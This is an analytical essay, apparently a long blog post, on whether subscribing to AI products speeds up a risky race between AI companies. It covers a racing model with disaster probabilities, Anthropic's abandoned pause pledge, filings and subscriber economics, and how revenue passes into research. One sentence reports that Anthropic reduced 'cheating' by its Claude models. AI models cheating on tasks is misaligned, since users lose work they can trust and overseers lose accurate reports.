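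The teams stop cutting safety when both reach 0.5, where each has a 25% chance of winning safely. If one team cut further, to 0.4, its chance of winning would rise again, to 59.5%, but its chance of winning safely would fall to 23.8%. If it went back up to 0.6, it would win only 40.5% of the time, and safely only 24.3% of the time. Neither team can do better by changing its safety level alone, although both started with twice the chance of winning safely. The chance of disaster has risen from zero to 50%.

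The formulas in the paper give the following chances of disaster for this race and for some variations on it:

| Race | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

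Less enmity reduces the risk because a team loses less when its rival wins. A higher µ reduces it because capability then counts for more in the score, so a team gains less by skimping on precautions. More teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability counts for a lot. In that case, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

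Surprisingly, information makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak will cut its precautions to compensate. If all the capabilities are public, the leader can work out how many precautions it can take before the second team overtakes it. With e = 1, its safety level equals its lead, so a leader who is ahead by 0.1 takes only a tenth of the possible precautions.

### The assumptions behind the 50%

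The 50% figure assumes one race with one winner, so it shouldn't be read as a forecast. The chatbot market hasn't worked like that so far. Google started late and now has a successful product, and OpenAI and Anthropic both have large businesses. The assumption may fit better if AI becomes able to improve itself quickly, since a small lead could then grow into a decisive one. Some companies seem to expect something like this. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's stock-market filing to mean that the company's core plan is to have AI build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails.

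The model also assumes that every precaution slows a team down. A commenter on the paper in the LessWrong thread *AI arms race* objected that teams need some kinds of safety to be effective in the real world. The objection is right about faults that customers can see. People don't want to pay for an agent that deletes their files, and Anthropic greatly reduced cheating between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 while it was competing hard for business. But customers can't tell whether a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, so they can't reward the company that reduces it to 1 in 100,000.

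An enmity of 1 is probably too high as well, since few executives would consider a competitor's victory as bad as human extinction. Lowering enmity to 0.5 removes the risk completely if the teams know nothing about their capabilities. But AI companies know a lot, because they publish test results and try out each other's products, so the 42% in the last column is more relevant.

The model doesn't include customers or investors, so it doesn't directly show what a subscription does. A successful product might attract new teams, make losing to a rival worse, or reveal how far ahead the leader is. All of these usually increase the risk. But the revenue could also help the leader pull further ahead, and when capabilities are public, a bigger lead makes the winner safer. Whether a payment increases the risk in the model therefore depends partly on which company receives it.

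### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic once promised to pause for safety, which the teams in the model can't do without risking losing the race. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the protections that each level required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. But the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen the restrictions in an extreme emergency caused by a reckless actor, and from version 2.0 on, Anthropic stated in a footnote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer went ahead without equivalent ones.

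Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause AI development when it released version 3.0 of its safety policy on 24 February 2026. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reported that the company told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, quotes the company's fuller argument that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

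This is the clearest case of a company naming competition as its reason for giving up a safety commitment. The argument has some force. If a pause would only hand the lead to someone more reckless, it would make the world less safe, and in the model, a team that keeps full safety while its rival cuts corners usually loses. But the promise would have mattered only under competition, because a company with no rivals close behind could pause whenever it liked without having promised anything.

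The change also came after great commercial success for the whole industry. The influence of paying customers would be hard to separate from that of investors and governments, and Anthropic doesn't try to separate them in its explanation.

### The filing's warnings about competition

Anthropic repeated some of this to investors when it filed to go public in October 2026. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the company said its success depends largely on developing the best frontier intelligence. The company acknowledged that this goal could conflict with its safety practices, and that capabilities might "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" matching safety measures.

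Companies have legal reasons to list everything that could go wrong in a registration statement, so a warning there doesn't show what the company plans to do. Still, Anthropic told its future stockholders in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that falling behind would hurt the business, and they will probably remember it. The filing also describes some protection against pressure from them. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which the law requires to balance stockholders' financial interests against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company will elect most of the board.

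*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to the filing, Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. A company that relies on AI to move faster has fewer people who know in detail what it has built, so haste could become harder to notice.

### If states and investors drive the race anyway

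One reply is that the race would go on even if nobody subscribed, because governments want AI for military and economic power. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives this as a reason not to stop, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Races between governments may also be worse than races between companies. *AI race*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that they could increase global instability and make war between great powers more likely.

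Government support is unlikely to be all that matters, at least in the United States. In February 2026 President Trump said that he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after a dispute about surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic still took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of that year, nearly all of it presumably from private customers. If the company had depended mainly on the government, losing that support should have hurt it more.

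Investors are harder to set aside, since they put up much of the money before customers pay. But they invest because they expect customers later, so the two influences aren't independent. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the communication scholar Dave Karpf treats them as parts of the same race, describing a handful of companies that compete for both market share and investors' cash.

The reply is more convincing as an argument that consumers in particular matter little. Forlini describes competition as especially strong for business customers, and a person with a $20 plan doesn't affect what those customers spend. Anthropic and OpenAI would still compete for banks and software companies if every household cancelled.

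### If the leader is careful

Amodei defends Anthropic by arguing that a successful and careful company can make its rivals more careful too, which he calls a "race to the top". He says that when a recruit joins because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Outsiders can't easily check this account, but GovAI provides some independent support. It says that safety frameworks like Anthropic's have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

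Amodei writes that the race to the top works best for the leading company, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Recent evidence suggests that this effect is large. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers thought that much of the increase came from AI assistance. During those weeks, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which called for slower progress and warned that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom.

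Anthropic's only unilateral commitment at that point was to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. It went further on 30 November. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has delayed the main training of its next generation of models by at least six weeks. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and it is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. After training any model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using that model for research on better ones.

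This is evidence against the bleakest view of the race, in which no company can ever risk slowing down alone. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But six weeks is short compared with the acceleration that METR found. Even if the delay stopped all progress at Anthropic, six more weeks at the doubled pace would bring the company to where it would have been after twelve weeks at last year's pace.

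Whether other companies also delay training matters more. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails, and Altman and Elon Musk had welcomed Amodei's first proposal in September. But a company gives up much less by supporting a rule for everyone than by slowing down alone. If the others keep their schedules, the delay will have shortened the lead of a company that was trying to be careful. Anthropic has asked Congress for a law that would prevent this problem.

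### If profit reduces the hurry

A company with plenty of satisfied customers might feel able to wait, while one that is losing them might take risks to win them back. At Uber, for example, the engineers who disabled the brake were trying to save a unit with poor market prospects, and a more successful unit might have left it on. OpenAI's "code red" in 2025 was also a response to losing ground. If so, someone who cancels her subscription to slow OpenAI down could push it to take more risks.

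The two companies' positions in late 2026 fit it too. Anthropic brought in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year, by Mowshowitz's account, and it delayed its next model. Forlini reports that OpenAI expects to burn through $45 billion this year and is struggling to complete a funding round. OpenAI has announced no such delay. But a comparison of two companies is weak evidence, especially since Anthropic was founded by people who left OpenAI partly over safety. OpenAI also has $130 billion on its balance sheet, so it isn't short of cash.

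Google was one of the most profitable companies in the world in December 2022, yet it declared an emergency because ChatGPT, a free chatbot, threatened its profits from search. Companies seem to hurry when they are losing their position, however much money they have. Success can also create obligations that make it harder to slow down. Mills puts Anthropic's spending commitments for computing at $750 billion, and some of the agreements require minimum payments even if demand falls. A company with such commitments needs to keep selling, so it needs models that people prefer to its rivals'.

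A popular ChatGPT may therefore reduce the pressure on OpenAI to rush while increasing it on Google. These effects are unlikely to cancel out, because a growing market also attracts companies that might otherwise have stayed away, such as Amazon with its new open model. The total amount people spend on AI is thus a more likely cause of haste than any one company's share.

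## What one subscription adds to a company's income

OpenAI can't spend all of a $20 payment on new models. A card company or an app store takes a share first, and OpenAI then has to pay for the chips and electricity that answer the subscriber's questions. The remainder is the most that her payment could directly add to research:

money left over = price − payment fees − serving cost

OpenAI keeps most of the $20 if she asks a few questions a day. If she runs coding agents for hours every day on the same plan, OpenAI probably loses money on her.

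American businesses commonly pay about 3% plus 30 cents to process a card payment, or roughly $1 on a $20 subscription. Apple's standard commission on a subscription bought inside an iPhone app is 30% in the first year, or $6, and 15% after that, though a company as large as OpenAI may have better terms. Subscribing in the iPhone app instead of on the website may therefore leave OpenAI with about $5 less a month, without saving the subscriber anything.

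### How much use $20 buys

The cost of serving a subscriber is harder to estimate, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes an average. The best public test of 2026 is by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which bought every paid plan from both companies. Tom's Guide's *'The math doesn't work'* reports that the firm ran long coding tasks on each plan until it reached the weekly limit, then calculated what the same number of tokens (words or parts of words that the model reads or writes) would have cost at pay-per-use prices. At those prices, a $200 ChatGPT plan allowed about $14,000 of use a month, and a $200 Claude plan about $8,000.

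These figures are retail prices, so they don't mean that OpenAI loses $14,000 on anyone. To estimate costs, SemiAnalysis assumed a 75% margin, meaning that the companies charge pay-per-use customers four times what it costs to generate the tokens. A fully used $200 ChatGPT plan would then cost OpenAI $3,500 a month, and OpenAI would lose money on any subscriber who used more than 5.7% of the allowance (200/3,500).

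TechSpot reports that the break-even point on the $20 plans is 11.4% of the allowance for ChatGPT Plus and about 20% for Claude Pro. Those percentages imply that ChatGPT Plus allows about $700 of use a month at pay-per-use prices, which would cost OpenAI about $175 to provide. Claude Pro allows about $400, which would cost Anthropic about $100.

The 75% margin is the weak point. The blogger dshr (2026), who is sceptical of the companies' finances, calls it implausible. In *Anthropic*, a June note for the data firm PitchBook, the analyst Rolfes (2026) estimated Anthropic's overall gross margin at about 44%. If pay-per-use prices included only that margin, ChatGPT Plus would break even at about 5% of the allowance.

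Anthropic's accounts suggest that 44% was too low by then. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that compute and infrastructure took 48% of the company's revenue in the second quarter of 2026. That includes the cost of training new models, so the compute for serving customers must have taken less than 48%. The true margin on pay-per-use sales is probably between the two estimates, at least at Anthropic.

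### A light user and a heavy one

Suppose a light user sends ten requests a day, or 300 a month. For each one the model reads 2,000 tokens, including earlier parts of the conversation, and writes 1,000, including reasoning that she may never see. OpenAI's costs aren't public, but Anthropic's prices can stand in for them. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies. Her month of use would cost

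300 × (2,000 × $4 + 1,000 × $20) / 1,000,000 = $8.40

at pay-per-use prices. If serving her costs a quarter of that, OpenAI spends $2.10 on her.

The table compares her with heavier users of ChatGPT Plus, all of whom pay $20 by card on the website. A minus sign means the subscriber costs more than she pays.

| Use in a month | Value at pay-per-use prices | Left over with a 75% margin | Left over with a 44% margin |
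| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 short requests | $8.40 | $16.90 | $14.30 |
| 10% of the allowance | $70 | $1.50 | −$20.20 |
| Half of the allowance | $350 | −$68.50 | −$177 |
| All of the allowance | $700 | −$156 | −$373 |

A light user leaves OpenAI with $14 to $17 a month, or roughly $170 to $200 a year, whichever estimate of its margin is right. For someone who uses a tenth of the allowance, the choice of estimate decides whether she is barely profitable or costs twice what she pays.

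Some subscribers use far more than they pay for. In *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, Willison added up his coding agents' usage over 30 days and found he had used $2,180.16 worth of tokens for $200. Even assuming a 75% margin, serving him cost about $545. He calls himself only a moderately heavy user and doesn't run agents around the clock.

The companies can afford people like him because most subscribers stay far below their limits, according to Tom's Guide. If nine in ten ChatGPT Plus subscribers were like the light user and one in ten used half the allowance, OpenAI would keep about $8 per subscriber with a 75% margin. If two in ten were heavy users, it would keep nothing. OpenAI doesn't publish the real proportions, so outsiders can't tell what the average subscriber adds. But a person deciding whether to pay knows roughly how much she uses, and her own row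 in the table is more relevant to her than the average.

A company's revenue doesn't reflect the money it loses on a heavy user. If she pays $20 a month and costs $100 a month to serve, the full $20 still counts towards the sales figures that investors see.

### When the same question costs more

The cost of an extra question depends on when someone asks it. SemiAnalysis explained in an earlier analysis of the Chinese developer DeepSeek that a chip can work on many customers' requests at once, and that larger batches make each token cheaper but make each customer wait longer. At a quiet hour, one more request may join a batch the company would have run anyway, adding almost nothing to the company's costs.

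When chips are scarce, an extra request can cost more to serve than the average one. Anthropic spent heavily on short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026. It said this compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its long-term contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Sacra puts this spending at $5 billion. The spending was the main reason Anthropic returned to an operating loss after a profit in the second quarter.

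Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that customers have wanted more compute than it has, according to Wallstreetcn's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026). If Anthropic can't get more chips quickly, a subscriber's requests may use chips that could have served a business customer or run an experiment. A heavy user might then slow research very slightly. This is a poor reason to leave agents running all night, because Anthropic can tighten its limits, as it has done before, or use the extra demand to justify ordering more chips.

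### How fast serving gets cheaper

The price of a given quality of answer is falling quickly. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

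If the light user wanted only the quality of answer she gets today, the cost of serving her would fall within a year from $2.10 to about 16 cents. OpenAI would keep about $2 more each month, a small change because it already keeps most of her payment. The heavy user who costs $87.50 would cost less than $7 and become profitable.

But people usually move on to newer models and new tasks. Token use has grown faster than the cost per token has fallen, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall*, so serving subscribers has become more expensive. Much of the increase comes from agents, which read files, run software, check the result and try again, while a chatbot may write a few hundred tokens in reply to a quick question.

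Newer models can lower or raise costs. Customers' cost per task fell 40% from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic sells for more demanding work, costs two and a half times as much per token as Opus 5.5. Epoch AI's 13-fold figure is therefore a good guide to what today's answers will cost next year, but it is a poor guide to the cost of serving next year's subscribers.

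### $240 in a company with $50 billion

OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. A $20-a-month plan brings in $240 a year, about five billionths of that, which OpenAI takes in roughly every 0.15 seconds. After fees and serving costs, a light user contributes about four billionths of the company's revenue.

OpenAI hasn't received the $50 billion in any actual year, and the company declined to tell Fortune how it calculates the figure, as Forlini notes. Anthropic's method is better known. According to a Reuters columnist quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of pay-per-use sales by 13, multiplies monthly subscription income by 12, and adds the two.

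OpenAI told investors that its actual revenue in the third quarter was $10 billion, up nearly 50%, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Four such quarters would make $40 billion. This is compatible with the higher annualized figure, which presumably reflects the end of the quarter, after sales had grown. Even with revenue of $40 billion, $240 would be six billionths of the total, so which figure is used makes no practical difference to a subscriber.

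According to Willison, about 50 million consumers paid for ChatGPT in February 2026, out of 900 million weekly users. OpenAI now has more than 100 million paying users, counting the seats that businesses buy for their staff. Dividing $50 billion by 100 million gives at most $500 per paying user a year, about twice the yearly price of a $20-a-month plan. But the $50 billion also includes advertising and what software developers pay to connect their programs to the models, so the average subscriber pays less than $500.

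### Who brings in the revenue

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said on 4 November 2026 that businesses accounted for more than half of the company's revenue, according to *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备* (吕, 2026), a report by the Chinese financial outlet Yicai. This majority is recent. Forlini reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter.

If consumers bring in a little under half of OpenAI's $50 billion a year, consumer revenue is somewhat less than $25 billion. The 50 million consumers who were paying in February would have brought in $12 billion a year at $20 a month each. More subscribers, more expensive plans and advertising presumably account for much of the difference. One subscription is about ten billionths of consumer revenue.

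Anthropic depends even less on individuals. Its prospectus, amended on 2 November 2026, divides revenue into subscriptions and usage, which customers pay for by the token. In the first nine months of the year, usage brought in $26.3 billion (79%) and subscriptions $6.9 billion (21%), according to Sacra. Wallstreetcn points out that subscriptions include the Team and Enterprise plans that organisations buy. The prospectus doesn't separate these from the Pro and Max plans for individuals, so individual subscribers must account for less than 21% of revenue, perhaps much less.

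Subscriptions' share of revenue has grown, though, from 17% in 2025 to 20% in the first half of 2026, by Wallstreetcn's figures. Subtracting the half-year subscription revenue from Sacra's nine-month total leaves about $3.7 billion for the third quarter, or nearly 22% of that quarter's revenue. Business spending on Claude has grown very quickly, but subscriptions have grown slightly faster.

A small share of customers pays most of the total. Sacra reports that 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 each in the twelve months to September and together paid $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue. They paid about $2.2 million each on average, as much as 9,000 people pay in a year for a $20-a-month plan. About 40 million smaller customers paid the remaining 26%, or about $230 each. A Claude Pro subscriber pays close to that average, and one large contract could replace the revenue from thousands of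 such subscribers.

### What a free user costs and brings in

A free user pays nothing, but the company still has to run the model for her. If she sends 100 messages a month and each costs as much as one of the light subscriber's, she costs OpenAI about 70 cents a month, or less if the free version uses a cheaper model. If the light subscriber switched to free use at that rate, OpenAI would lose the $16.90 a month it had been keeping and spend about 70 cents a month serving her. In cash terms, OpenAI would be slightly worse off than if she had stopped using it altogether.

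That comparison leaves out what free users bring in later. According to Wallstreetcn, Anthropic records the compute it gives them under sales and marketing, along with advertising and fees to sales partners. The whole category came to $3.8 billion in the first half of 2026. Anthropic says in its prospectus that free access is largely meant to build awareness and habits, and to turn people into paying customers over time. It also warns that this may fail, and that the free version may draw people away from paid plans.

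On the assumptions above, a free user costs the company about $8.40 a year, and a light subscriber leaves it about $200 a year. The company therefore breaks even if roughly one free user in 24 later subscribes for a year. About one in 18 of ChatGPT's weekly users was paying in February, which suggests that serving free users is a reasonable gamble, although that figure isn't a conversion rate.

A free user may also bring in money without subscribing. Sacra reports that OpenAI has tested advertisements in the free version of ChatGPT and in Go, its cheapest paid plan. OpenAI told Fortune that its advertising business is "scaling rapidly". Advertisers would need to pay only 70 cents a month to cover the cost of the free user in this example. Anthropic sells no advertising and has pledged to keep it out of Claude, so its free users can offset their costs only in less direct ways.

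The most valuable of these is probably what people do at work. According to Wallstreetcn, Anthropic's prospectus attributes much of Claude's spread to software developers and other professionals who started using it themselves and then pushed for it inside their organisations. Even Enterprise users who don't use Claude's coding agent spend just under $75 a month on average. If someone persuades an office of 20 people to adopt Claude, and each spends about that much, Anthropic gains nearly $1,500 a month, or nearly 75 times the price of her own $20 plan. She could do this with a free account too. If she wants to limit what she contributes to an AI company, what she recommends at work therefore matters at least as much as her own subscription.

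Free users also contribute feedback and a larger audience, though the audience may matter less to OpenAI than it used to. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that the company wants its employees to focus on raising short-term revenue instead of adding users. A free user who ignores advertisements, never upgrades and doesn't talk about the product is probably a small net cost. OpenAI serves such users because it can't tell in advance which free users will later subscribe.

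For the light user, pay-per-use access would earn OpenAI more than the free version but less than a subscription. She would pay $8.40 a month, leaving OpenAI with about $6, before card fees, instead of nearly $17. A heavy user would pay hundreds of dollars for what she now gets for $20, and OpenAI would make a profit on her instead of a loss.

### Running an open-weight model

Open-weight models are models anyone can download. A person who runs one on her own computer pays for the computer and the electricity. The developer receives nothing from her, spends nothing on serving her and doesn't see her conversations. Small models can run on a good laptop, but the strongest ones can't. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, consists of 2.8 trillion numbers, which would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory even compressed to half a byte each.

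Most people who want a model of that size have to use a hosting company, such as the American firm Fireworks, which offers Kimi K3 from computers in the United States. They still pay to have the model run, but the money goes to the host, and the developer may get none of it.

Some open-weight developers have shown little interest in making money from customers. SemiAnalysis wrote that DeepSeek ran its public service in very large batches, which made it slow, to keep most of its chips for research. A subscription to such a company would hardly have changed its budget, because it wasn't trying to make money from users.

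An open-weight model can still affect the companies its users have left. The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on one of Moonshot's, which gives it more control over its costs and makes it less dependent on Claude, according to Sacra. Cheap alternatives also push prices down. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, and Nolan suggests that competitors' price cuts may have been one cause. A light user who moves from ChatGPT to an open-weight model takes about $17 a month away from OpenAI, and if enough others move too, those who stay may pay less.

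## Whether more revenue means more spending on new models

A light user of ChatGPT Plus leaves OpenAI with roughly $15 a month after fees and serving costs. OpenAI could spend that on research, keep it in the bank, or raise $15 less from investors. The pass-through is how much its spending on future models rises for each extra dollar of revenue. If the pass-through is zero, the woman with the upgrade offer could subscribe without adding to the danger from later models.

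### Selling shares instead

Brendan Long argues that extra revenue doesn't increase spending on new models, because the big AI companies aren't short of money. If OpenAI wanted another billion dollars, it would sell stock. His $20-a-month subscription probably makes investors willing to pay slightly more for that stock, so OpenAI can raise the billion by selling slightly fewer shares. Existing shareholders keep slightly more of the company, and the research budget stays the same.

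Dilution is the fall in the existing owners' percentage when a company sells new shares. Suppose a company has a million shares, which investors value at $100 each, and it sells 250,000 new ones to pay for $25 million of research. The original owners' percentage falls from 100% to 80%, but the company is now worth $125 million, so their stake is still worth $100 million.

If customers bring in an extra $5 million after costs, the company is worth $105 million before the sale and has to raise only $20 million. It sells about 190,000 shares at $105 each, and the original owners keep 84%, worth $105 million. The company spends $25 million on research in both cases, so the extra $5 million has all gone to the original owners.

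OpenAI has been trying to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. If that is the value before the sale, the new investors would get about 1.6% of the company, so the existing shareholders' stakes would shrink only slightly.

Long's argument works if the company already funds all the research it considers worthwhile and investors will supply any shortfall at a fair price, which they don't always do.

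### Shares that investors undervalue

Managers usually know more about their company than investors do. Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen (1988), drawing on earlier work by Stewart Myers and Nicholas Majluf, explained how this makes selling shares expensive for a good company. Investors can't tell good companies from bad ones, so they pay an average price for shares in either.

Suppose the owners in the example know that their company is worth $150 million, while investors still value it at $100 million. If they sell 250,000 shares, they keep 80% of the company, which is then worth $175 million plus any profit from the research. Their original stake was worth $150 million, so the research has to make a profit of more than $12.5 million on the $25 million for them to gain. If customers supplied the money, the owners would gain from any research that earned more than it cost. An extra $5 million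 from customers could therefore pay for research that the owners would otherwise have turned down.

Borrowing doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Lenders can't tell good companies from bad ones either, and they may charge more interest or refuse to lend as a company's debts grow.

The people who run AI companies seem quite likely to think investors undervalue their companies, since some of them expect to build machines that can do most human work. They might also care so much about building these machines first that they would sell shares at almost any price. The theory alone isn't enough to determine how much a customer's money matters.

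### Whether companies with more cash invest more

Fazzari and colleagues tested the idea on 422 American manufacturers between 1970 and 1984. They reasoned that a company that finds outside money expensive will hold on to its profits, so they grouped the companies by how much they paid out in dividends. The 49 companies most likely to be short of money had paid out less than a tenth of their income in at least ten of the fifteen years. For each group, they estimated an equation of this form:

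investment / capital = usual level + b × Q + c × (cash flow / capital)

Q is the ratio of a company's market value to the cost of replacing its plant and equipment, and it is used here as a measure of how good investors think the company's prospects are. The number c is the extra investment that goes with an extra dollar of cash flow when Q stays the same. It was 0.46 for the 49 companies and 0.23 for the 334 companies with the highest dividends.

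The gap was even larger from 1970 to 1975, at 0.67 against 0.25. Value Line, the investment service that later supplied the data, did not yet cover most of the 49 companies because they were too obscure. This fits the theory that outside money is expensive because investors know too little about the companies seeking it.

Nine years later, Kaplan and Zingales (1997), in *Do Investment-Cash Flow Sensitivities Provide Useful Measures of Financing Constraints?*, went back to the same 49 companies. They read the annual reports and news coverage for each year and judged whether the company could have raised more money. In 85% of cases it could have invested more if it had wanted to. They then sorted the companies by how short of money they had really been, and the pattern reversed:

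| How the researchers grouped the companies | Number | Extra investment per extra dollar of cash flow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest dividends | 49 | 46 cents |
| Low dividends | 39 | 36 cents |
| All other dividend levels | 334 | 23 cents |
| Never short of money, from annual reports | 19 | 70 cents |
| Possibly short in some year | 8 | 18 cents |
| Probably short in some year | 22 | 34 cents |

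Hewlett-Packard was one of the 49. Its managers wrote in 1982 that paying for growth out of the company's own funds had never held it back, and it had plenty of cash. Yet its investment rose by about $1.15 for each extra dollar of cash flow.

The two teams never agreed. Fazzari and colleagues replied in *Investment-cash flow sensitivities are useful* that the critics had used a flawed method to decide which companies were short of money. Kaplan and Zingales answered in *Investment-Cash Flow Sensitivities are not Valid Measures of Financing Constraints* that these objections were either wrong or supported their own case.

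The dispute matters little to a subscriber, because both teams found that investment rises with cash flow and disagreed only about why. Long infers "my payment has no effect" from "OpenAI isn't short of money", but that may not follow. Hewlett-Packard's managers, for example, could have borrowed, but they seem to have preferred to grow only as fast as their own profits allowed.

The other explanation is that cash flow goes up when demand rises, and a company that sells more calculators needs a bigger factory. In that case customers still cause the investment, but through their demand for the product rather than the cash they provide.

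### When expensive money doesn't matter

Kaplan and Zingales also used a simple model to show that a company can pay a lot for outside money without depending on its customers' cash. In simpler notation than theirs, the result is

pass-through = a / (a + b)

Here a is how quickly the cost of outside money rises as the company raises more, and b is how quickly the return on investment falls as it invests more. Suppose each additional billion dollars raised from investors costs one percentage point more than the last, and each additional billion spent on research returns three points less. Then a is 1, b is 3, and an extra dollar of cash raises investment by 25 cents. If outside money costs 10% however much the company raises, a is zero and an extra dollar of cash doesn't raise investment at all, even though 10% is expensive.

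So a high cost of capital at OpenAI wouldn't by itself refute Long, because the test is whether the next billion dollars costs more to raise than the last. This formula also can't give a pass-through above one, because it only covers how a company decides to use its own cash. The pass-through could exceed one only if customers changed what investors or suppliers are willing to provide.

The coefficients from the 1970s don't apply directly to AI because they describe profitable manufacturers buying machinery, while OpenAI uses up tens of billions of dollars a year. American companies' investment also seems to have become less closely tied to their cash flow since then. I think the two studies are good evidence that a pass-through well above zero is common, even among companies that could raise money elsewhere, but poor evidence of its size at OpenAI.

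### Bigger markets get more research

Economists have studied the effect of demand on research most closely in the drug industry. The main difficulty is that a good drug creates its own market, so a link between sales and research could run in either direction. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, addressed this by using the ageing of the American baby boomers, which no drug company caused. They worked out which age groups used each type of drug, then calculated how each market would have changed if only the number and incomes of people of each age had changed. They compared these changes with the drugs that American regulators approved.

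A 1% increase in the potential market led to about 4% more new non-generic drugs. Separate data suggested that the same increase went with about 4% more actual sales, so the number of new drugs grew roughly in proportion to sales. The timing suggested that companies had started the research 10 to 20 years before the demand arrived.

In the theoretical model behind the study, companies keep doing more research until there is nothing left to gain from it, and research spending rises by a dollar for each extra dollar of yearly profit in the market. Rivals of the company with the best drug do all of this research, because that company would mostly be replacing its own product. The model is too extreme, since OpenAI does research while it sells a leading product. But it suggests that some of the research that ChatGPT's profits encourage may happen at Google or Anthropic.

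A later study, *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues, 2014), found a much weaker response. It used sales from 14 countries and isolated the changes in demand that came from national income and from deaths from the relevant diseases. When a market grew by 10%, the number of new drugs grew by only about 2.3%. Each additional drug required about $2.5 billion of extra revenue. Accounting estimates at the time put the cost of developing a drug at $800 million to $1 billion, which would mean that 32 to 40 cents of each extra dollar of revenue went into research.

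Dubois and colleagues suggest that the response is weak because more drugs in a market mean more competition and lower profits, and because researchers use up the easiest ideas first. Most earlier studies they review found that a 10% larger market led to about 5% more new drugs. Some found much stronger responses, partly because they counted different things, such as clinical trials.

These percentages give a rough idea of how much an extra dollar of revenue would add to OpenAI's research spending. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI had committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If half of that goes to research and revenue is $40 billion a year, its third-quarter rate, OpenAI spends about 63 cents on research compute for every dollar of revenue. An extra dollar would then add about 63 cents if research spending grows in proportion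 to revenue, as Acemoglu and Linn's result would suggest, or about 14 cents if it responds as weakly as Dubois and colleagues found.

I doubt that either figure is very accurate for AI. A patent protects a new drug for years, while rivals can match a new AI model in months, so an AI company has less reason to expect its current sales to continue. AI investors are also betting on markets that barely exist yet, such as AI that replaces whole teams of staff. If those hopes justify most of the spending, current chatbot subscriptions affect it less than drug sales affected spending on new drugs.

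### Cash in the bank

Revenue can affect research by adding to a company's cash, changing what investors will pay, or justifying orders for more computing power. Cash is currently the least important of these.

OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in cash this year and reportedly has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If it can spend all of that, the money would last almost three years at the present rate, or until early 2028 if its cash use doubled each year. Such growth is plausible, since the company's compute budget has roughly tripled in a year and its operating loss was $13.5 billion last quarter, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*.

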